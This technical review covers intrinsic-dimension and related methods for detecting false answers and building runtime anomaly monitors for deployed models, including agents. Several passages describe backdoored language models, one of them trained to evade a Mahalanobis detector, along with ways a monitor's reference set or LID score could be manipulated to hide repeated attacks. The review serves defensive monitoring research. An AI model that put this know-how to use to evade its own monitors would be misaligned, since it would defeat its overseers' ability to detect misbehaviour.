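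LID's advantage over semantic entropy depended on the prompt. When the prompt included five worked examples, LID scored at most 0.01 higher in three of four comparisons and 0.012 lower in the fourth.

The useful quantity was also probably not local. Detection kept improving as the neighbourhood grew, and was best when the neighbourhood included nearly the whole dataset. At that size, the MLE compares the distance to the furthest answer with the distances to all the others, so it describes where an answer lies relative to the whole dataset. The method may work partly because false answers lie in a different region from true ones, and only partly because of the dimension around them.

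An absolute threshold would also have to be reset often. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, its average LID tended to rise along with its accuracy, even though a higher LID was a sign of a false answer when they compared answers from a single version of the model.

### Using dimension to choose a layer

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, repeated the LID method on newer models, following Yin and colleagues' rule for choosing the layer. On the same questions they tested a probe, a small classifier trained on one layer's representations of 9,000 labelled answers. Three of their datasets also appear in the earlier study, whose results for the corrected MLE are in the first column:

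| Dataset | LID, Llama-2-7B (2024) | LID, Llama-3.1-8B | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | LID, Mistral-7B | Probe, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.506 | 0.671 | 0.527 | 0.847 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.517 | 0.781 | 0.552 | 0.798 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.752 | 0.497 | 0.850 |

Over all five datasets, LID averaged 0.530 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral, and the probe averaged 0.725 and 0.853.

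LID may have done poorly partly because Llama often kept writing after it had answered, so its last token could belong to irrelevant text. Cutting each answer after the first sentence raised the probe's average for Llama to 0.875, but LID's only to 0.584. LID also did badly on Mistral, which usually stopped on its own. LID's layer rule tended to choose a layer well short of the best one. The studies also graded answers differently, one by word overlap and the other mostly with a language model as judge, although Yin and colleagues reported similar results under other grading rules. None of this clearly explains a drop from about 0.75 to nearly 0.5, so the original result may be specific to the older models or to details of the set-up.

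Wang, Cao and colleagues found another use for dimension, choosing which layer to probe. They ran TwoNN on every layer and often saw two peaks, one in the middle layers and a higher one near the output. They suggest that the first reflects the text's meaning and the second its exact wording, as the model gets closer to predicting the next word. They choose the layer at the first peak, but skip that peak if the estimate then climbs steadily to a higher value over the next seven layers. For example, if the dimensions were 8, 12, 15, 13, 11, 14 and 18, they would choose the third layer.

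Probes at the chosen layer did better than probes at the layer with the highest dimension, which averaged 0.684 for Llama and 0.807 for Mistral. A fairer baseline is to train a probe on every layer and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. This scored 0.725 and 0.846, almost the same as the dimension rule, but took about 30 seconds instead of 10. On two summarization datasets, the dimension rule was better by 0.02 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral. Dimension is a quick way to choose a layer, but detection still requires a probe trained on labelled data.

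### Counting directions within one text

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, measure how many directions the representations of a single text span. They collect one layer's token vectors into a matrix and count the singular values $\sigma_i$ that are not much smaller than the largest:

$$D_\tau = \#\left\{i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau\right\}$$

For singular values of 100, 40, 12 and 5 and a tolerance $\tau$ of 10, the score is 3. The score is a linear measure, closer to the participation ratio than to LID. A model reading a false claim may represent both the claim and signs that something is wrong with it, which would add directions to the representation.

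The score's AUROC for three models was between 0.63 and 0.67 on FAVA, a set of texts with marked factual errors, and between 0.57 and 0.62 on summaries that annotators had checked against their sources. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the score caught 12% to 18% of the texts with errors. It had a higher AUROC than an earlier score based on hidden representations in all six comparisons, and caught a larger share of the texts with errors in five. These figures are optimistic because Raimondi and colleagues report results from the best layer for each model.

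Length could also explain part of the result. The score can't exceed the number of tokens, so longer texts can score higher, and they also have more room for an error. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing texts of similar length. They also don't subtract the average vector first, so a large average can raise $\sigma_1$ and lower the count without any change in how the tokens vary.

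### A shift in the average

Simple probes may succeed because true and false answers have different average representations. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three models and three datasets of paired true and false examples. They defined a direction $\delta$ as the average representation of the false examples minus that of the true ones. Scoring each example by its position along $\delta$ alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression using all coordinates reached 0.952, so $\delta$ alone gives about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. $\delta$ accounts for less than 3% of the total variance.

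Removing $\delta$ from the representations reduced the AUROC to 0.499. This drop is guaranteed for a logistic regression, because removing $\delta$ makes the two averages equal, and with equal averages the best-fitting weights are all zero. The result therefore doesn't rule out other differences, such as in spread or local dimension. The comparison with twelve more elaborate detectors is better evidence, since none of them beat the logistic regression.

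LID is poorly suited to detecting this kind of shift. Suppose true answers fill one flat square and false answers fill an identical square beside it. A probe separates them perfectly, but the LID is 2 in both. Measuring LID against true answers only would help a little, because false answers would then be further away. If the shift accounts for 3% of the variance and the groups are equally large and equally spread out, the typical distance between a true and a false answer is only about 3% longer than the distance between two true ones. The group averages are 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along $\delta$, but distances combine differences in thousands of directions, so the difference along $\delta$ has little effect on the total.

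Lee and colleagues did not include LID among their baselines. Wang, Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same answers, and their results are what a mean shift would produce. A more direct test would be to subtract each group's average from its members and estimate LID again. If LID still separated true from false answers, it would be measuring something that the shift doesn't explain.

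### Detecting anomalies without labelled examples

A detector trained on labelled attacks or errors learns what those particular ones look like. Nobody has such examples of an unforeseen situation, so only detectors that can do without them are relevant there:

| Detector | What it needs labelled anomalies for |
|---|---|
| LID at every layer, for images | Training the logistic regression |
| LID and curvature, for prompts | Training the classifier, except in a version that uses outlier detection |
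| Neighbour or Mahalanobis distance | Nothing, if the user sets the threshold by the false positive rate on normal data |
| LID of answers | Nothing, with the direction fixed as "high means false" |
| D-Score | Choosing the layer, tolerance and threshold |
| Probes for false answers | Training the probe |

Yung and colleagues tested their prompt features by replacing the classifier with two outlier detectors that don't train on adversarial prompts. Accuracy fell from 0.992 to about 0.91. One detector, the local outlier factor, wrongly flagged 4.7% of normal prompts and missed 16% of adversarial ones. If 50 of 10,000 prompts were adversarial, it would catch 42 of them and raise about 470 false alarms. The other detector, an isolation forest, wrongly flagged 9% of normal prompts and missed about 10% of adversarial ones.

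Probes for false answers may also transfer poorly between datasets. Lee and colleagues found that the direction $\delta$ in one dataset is roughly perpendicular to that in another, so a probe trained on false trivia answers may not detect unfaithful dialogue. LID transferred better in Yin and colleagues' tests, where using neighbours from a different dataset lowered the AUROC by less than 0.04. But this is of little use on Llama-3.1 and Mistral, where LID was already only slightly better than guessing.

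## Building and testing a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor runs beside a deployed model and flags individual inputs or outputs. To build one from local intrinsic dimension (LID), an engineer must choose a layer, a reference set, a neighbourhood size and a threshold, usually without knowing what the anomalies will look like. The estimate for a single input is noisy, and most alarms are false when anomalies are rare. LID is therefore probably more useful as one score among several than as an alarm on its own.

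### Deciding what the alarm means

A test on speech recognition illustrates why developers need to settle what an alarm means first. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) measured LID in two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, on 918 recordings of people reading aloud. They altered each recording with random noise, babble, a second speaker's voice, or one of two attacks computed to disrupt the model. The alterations ranged from as loud as the speech (0 decibels) to a hundredth of its amplitude (40 decibels).

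All five alterations raised LID when they were loud. At 0 decibels, babble raised the average LID in wav2vec 2.0 by 7.5, more than the 6.2 for one of the attacks. An alarm for high LID would therefore confuse babble with an attack. LID also didn't closely track the number of errors. In WavLM, a second voice at 0 decibels raised LID by 4.6 and caused about one extra error per spoken word, while one attack raised LID by 16.0 and caused slightly fewer errors.

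An alarm could mean that a recording is unusual, that someone has tampered with it, or that the transcript is probably wrong. Each requires different test cases and a different response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also notes that different alerts may call for different actions, and that a monitor has to detect shifts in the whole data stream as well as single unfamiliar inputs.

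### Choosing the layer and the reference set

The best layer to monitor varies between models. Attacked speech differed most from noisy speech in the early layers. In the CIFAR-10 classifier from the 2018 work on adversarial images, LID was most informative at the final output. An engineer who has no examples of real anomalies can compare layers using artificially altered normal inputs, but the layer that best detects added noise may not be the best for other anomalies.

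Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by training a logistic regression on each recording's average LID at each of the 12 layers. It separated attacked recordings from noisy ones with an AUROC between 0.78 and 1.00. At 30 decibels, a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks also wrongly flagged between 0% and 62% of the noisy recordings, depending on the model and the attack.

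A live monitor would probably do worse. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each attack and loudness, but nobody running a monitor would know either in advance. They also computed the average shifts in LID by comparing attacked speech with other attacked speech, while a live monitor would have to compare it with stored normal speech. They seem to have labeled the attacks on wav2vec 2.0 inconsistently across their tables. At 20 decibels, an attack that adds only 0.05 to the error rate in one table succeeds on 78% of recordings in another, although success requires the error rate to rise by at least 0.2.

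The reference set should contain normal inputs from the system's actual users, without duplicates. Suppose an input has an LID of 20, estimated from 20 neighbours, and someone adds a near-copy of it to the reference set at a hundredth of the distance to the 20th neighbour. The estimate depends on the logarithm of the 20th neighbour's distance divided by each neighbour's distance. This is 4.6 for the near-copy and averages about 0.05 for the others, so the estimate falls to about 3.5. A monitor that automatically adds recent inputs to its reference set would therefore assign a low LID to a repeated attack from the second attempt onwards.

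Low LID also has causes other than memorization in image models. When Kamkari and colleagues ranked 1,600 images from Stable Diffusion's training data by FLIPD, blank images and placeholder icons were generally among the lowest. An alarm for memorized images would need to filter these out first.

### Choosing k

Take normal inputs with an LID of 20 and anomalous ones with an LID of 24, a difference similar to the effect of the loud second voice in WavLM. If the MLE's sampling errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about $d/\sqrt{k}$,

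$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{24-20}{\sqrt{20^2/k+24^2/k}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The AUROC is about 0.72 with 20 neighbours and 0.90 with 100. At a false positive rate of 5%, the monitor would catch 27% of the anomalies with 20 neighbours and 62% with 100.

This improvement depends on the neighbourhood staying local. In a reference set of 1,000 inputs, the nearest 100 are a tenth of the data and may include quite different kinds of input, whereas the nearest 20 are only 2%. To keep 100 neighbours within the closest 2%, the engineer needs 5,000 reference inputs.

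True LID also varies among normal inputs. If the true values have a standard deviation of 4 within each group, the AUROC with 100 neighbours drops from 0.90 to 0.73. Even a perfect estimator could not exceed 0.76, because the two groups' true values overlap.

### Setting thresholds and combining scores

The threshold should be set using normal inputs outside the reference set. An input in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so its dimension estimate is meaningless unless the program skips that match. If it isn't known whether anomalies raise or lower the estimate, the monitor needs both a low and a high threshold. Splitting a 5% false positive rate between them reduces the share of anomalies caught in the example with 100 neighbours from 62% to 51%.

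A monitor can combine LID and neighbour distance, which have different units, by converting both to ranks. If 3% of normal inputs have a higher LID than the new input and 1% have a larger distance, the two scores are 0.03 and 0.01, and the monitor keeps the smaller one. It computes the same combined score for the normal inputs to set a single threshold with the desired false positive rate. Likelihood can replace distance, which makes the method similar to the two-threshold rule for image models.

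Adding LID can make a good detector worse. Udayangani and colleagues added their LID score to BE-OE, a street-scene network retrained to recognize unfamiliar objects. With thresholds set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, the false positive rate fell from 59% to 39% on unusual objects in varied scenes. But it rose from 1.2% to 4.0% on synthetic objects and from 2.9% to 8.8% on real objects on roads. An engineer should therefore test LID in combination with the score already in use.

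### When anomalies are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a monitor flags 90% of anomalous inputs and 5% of normal ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 normal inputs, so only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Certifying that rate takes at least 1,110 normal inputs. With only that many, the threshold would depend on the most extreme one, so in practice the engineer would want many thousands.

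A second monitor could check only the inputs the first one flags. If it had the same detection rates and made independent errors, 81 real anomalies and about 250 false alarms would remain, so 24% of the alarms would be real. Two monitors that both react to long texts or noisy recordings would do worse, because they would both flag many of the same normal inputs.

### The response and recalibration

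When only 2% of alarms are real, blocking every flagged input would mostly affect ordinary users. It is more reasonable to log the input, ask the user to repeat it, or pass it to a slower check. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes a stronger response for AI agents, which is to halt the agent before its next step when the detector finds an anomaly. With a 5% false positive rate at each step and independent errors, a normal 50-step task would have a 92% chance of at least one false stop.

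Each model update changes the representations, so the engineer has to run the reference inputs through the new model and set the thresholds again. This requires keeping the inputs themselves, which may be impossible if they are private.

Even modest fine-tuning can make an existing threshold fail badly. In *Less is More*, fine-tuning RoBERTa on dialogues lowered the LID of dialogue tokens by 1.19 standard deviations. If the distributions are Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold that flagged the lowest 5% of these tokens before fine-tuning would flag about a third of them afterwards.

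### What each check costs

A neighbour search compares each input with every stored vector. With 10,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 41 million multiplications for one layer, and the vectors occupy about 80 megabytes at two bytes per number. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so checking one layer at every token adds about 0.5% more computation. With a million stored vectors, the search would take about half as much computation as the model.

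Street scenes require many estimates per image. An image of 2.1 million pixels has about 10,500 patches of 200 pixels each, and Udayangani and colleagues' method uses 7,600 reference patches. Comparing every image patch with every reference patch means computing about 80 million distances. In their timing comparison on an A100 graphics processor, the method was still among those that took 31 to 46 milliseconds per image, while the slowest method took 989 milliseconds.

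Estimates from diffusion models take longer. The normal bundle method evaluates the score 12,288 times for one CIFAR-10 image. FLIPD needs 3,072 derivative calculations for an exact result and far fewer for an approximate one. If its published time of 0.13 seconds covers a single noise level, trying 50 levels to find the knee would take 6.5 seconds. FLIPD also needs a diffusion model of the relevant data, which the owner of a classifier may not have.

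The denoising loss may be a substitute that needs less compute. Yeats and colleagues found that its estimates correlated highly with FLIPD's on images in Stable Diffusion 2. FLIPD gave negative estimates for these images at higher noise levels. A monitor should report a negative value as a measurement error because it would otherwise look like an extremely low LID.

### Monitoring a batch or a training run

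Averaging LID estimates over a batch removes much of the sampling error. Suppose the monitor estimates LID from 20 neighbours, and the LID of all 100 inputs in a batch rises from 20 to 24. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the batch average is about 0.45 before the change and 0.54 after it, so the rise is easy to detect. A fault that affects every recording, such as a broken microphone, could be obvious from the average even when single estimates are ambiguous.

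If only one of the 100 inputs is anomalous, however, the average rises by just 0.04. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes the same problem in agents. It averaged vectors representing an agent's steps and ran standard anomaly detectors on the result, but averaging diluted the anomalous steps, and the detectors' F1 scores were below 0.70. A monitor should therefore track both a running average and each input's score.

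Monitoring a training run is less urgent, so the estimate can take minutes. For a typical set of tens of thousands of vectors, *Less is More* reports about 10 minutes to compute one layer's representations and 20 minutes to compute the dimension estimates on a two-core processor. The arithmetic experiments, which took frequent measurements, used 48 processor-core hours per run. These calculations can run alongside training. With exact search, halving the number of tokens cuts the search time to a quarter. Houle and colleagues' distance cache avoids a separate search.

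### Three other monitors from 2026

A monitor can use a network's internal activity without estimating dimension. In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) run clean data through a network and record each unit's normal activation range, bounded by two extreme percentiles such as the 1st and 99th. They then count how many of a new input's activations fall outside their ranges. Their image network has 17,664 monitored activations, so a normal image would have about 350 out of range. For flagging an input, they suggest a threshold such as 10% of the activations, or 1,766. The network computes the activations anyway, so the check adds almost no time.

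RangeAD does not measure relationships between units. If two activations normally rise and fall together, an input that makes one high and the other low may still fall within both ranges, though a neighbour distance or Mahalanobis distance could detect it. Rotating the hidden vectors changes RangeAD's score but not neighbour-based LID, while rescaling a single unit changes neighbour-based LID but not RangeAD's score.

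RangeAD's image results are strong, but the test was fairly easy. The unfamiliar images were astronomical pictures and optical illusions, and many of the normal test images came from the network's own training data. Two of the three competing methods learned from only a tenth of the images because of memory limits. On tabular data, RangeAD had a higher average AUROC than almost all of its competitors even when it used untrained networks. Much of its success may therefore come from detecting unusual inputs, regardless of what the network has learned.

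In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) tries to predict when an image classifier will make a mistake. The method treats activations at five points in a ResNet-50 as signals, summarizes their frequencies and other statistics, and trains a small network on examples of correct and incorrect predictions. The detector needs one pass through the classifier and adds 5% to the number of parameters.

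Three training runs with different random seeds gave AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one run learned nothing useful. Removing one of the frequency analyses raised the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, which casts doubt on the spectral explanation. The classifier's own confidence had an AUROC of only 0.505, which is surprisingly low because confidence usually detects many errors.

Functional attribution tests whether an output comes from the same internal process as normal outputs. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, perturb the model's weights slightly 1,000 or 2,000 times and record how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted ones. For the new input, they measure the loss against the model's own original answer. If the new input uses the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, its loss should rise and fall with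 theirs, so a low correlation is suspicious.

They tested this mostly on backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants during training to make a model misbehave. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. Another had learned to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. The table compares the three monitors with the best competing score in each test:

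| Monitor and task | AUROC | Best competing score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RangeAD, 12 tabular datasets | 0.79 or more | 0.76 (autoencoder) | 2 ms per test set |
| RangeAD, unfamiliar images | 0.971 | 0.683 (DeepSVDD) | 13 ms per test set |
| RangeAD, gunshots among city sounds | 0.914 | 0.800 (autoencoder) | 10 ms per test set |
| Spectral monitor, classifier errors | 0.790 on average | 0.557 (ODIN) | One pass through the classifier |
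| Functional attribution, software-engineer backdoor | 0.982 | 0.761 (TED) | 12 s per text |
| Functional attribution, hidden backdoor | 1.000 | 0.910 (TED) | 12 s per text |
| Functional attribution, unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.906 (neighbour distance) | About 0.12 s per image |

The RangeAD times exclude the time the network takes to process the data. None of the three papers compares its monitor with LID, though each includes at least one distance-based method.

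The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.660 on the hidden backdoor. LID uses the same activations, so similar training could probably hide a backdoor from it too. Functional attribution's perfect score doesn't show that it resists attackers in general, because the model had learned to evade a different detector. Functional attribution also depends on a clean trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, its AUROC on an image backdoor fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

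Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. In the example with 5,085 alarms, attribution would take about 17 hours on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 14 days for all 100,000 inputs. The 12 seconds per text is an average over 939 texts that shared the same weight perturbations, so a text arriving alone would take much longer unless the system had stored the perturbed weights.

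### Agents and the largest models

There seems to be no public description of a deployed monitor that uses intrinsic dimension, and no published test of a LID alarm on agents or on the largest current models. Developers may have run such tests privately.

Researchers have measured the dimension of models' representations during reasoning, but only to study the models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the MLE with 20 neighbours to representations from 50 maths problems, with up to 30 generated tokens each, to see whether the middle layers are more compact. *Chaos in reason* (2026) estimated the related correlation dimension, which is based on how quickly the number of nearby pairs of points grows with distance. The estimate depended on the distance measure, so the paper treats it as an indicator of structure rather than a precise dimension.

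*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) comes closer to a monitor. It follows a model's representations over several turns of reasoning and uses their geometry to adjust the reasoning as it runs. However, it measures the curvature of their path and the trend in variance, not intrinsic dimension.

An LID monitor also needs access to the model's representations, which a company using a closed model over the internet doesn't have. The company could run the agent's text through an open model instead, but that would measure the text rather than the agent's internal processing. *TraceAegis* (2025) monitors agents through records of their calls to outside tools, because prompts and internal states are often confidential.

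### A test protocol

1. Fix the layer, k, direction and threshold before looking at the test anomalies. Leave whole kinds of anomaly out of development. For a speech monitor, that could mean developing it with babble and one attack, then testing it on a second voice and a different attack.
2. Keep all versions of one item on the same side of the split between training and test data. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues did this with their recordings, so their classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing a sentence it had already seen.
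3. Match normal and anomalous inputs for complexity and length. For images, compare examples with similar compressed file sizes.
4. Test LID, neighbour distance and vector length separately on the same layer and reference set, then test whether adding LID to the better of the other two helps. If it doesn't, use the simpler score.
5. Report the share of anomalies caught at the false positive rate the system will use, along with the results of every training run. With 100 test anomalies and 90 caught, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 normal inputs give only about ten false alarms.
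6. Replay normal data in time order, with thresholds from the earliest part, and see how the false positive rate changes. Repeat this after a model update, both with the old thresholds and after recalibration.
7. Test an attacker who knows the monitor and tries to keep the LID normal. If outsiders can influence the training data, also test a model that has learned to hide its anomalies.
8. Run the monitor on live inputs without acting on its alarms, and have people review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged inputs. Reviewing only the alarms would reveal how many are false, but not how many anomalies the monitor misses.
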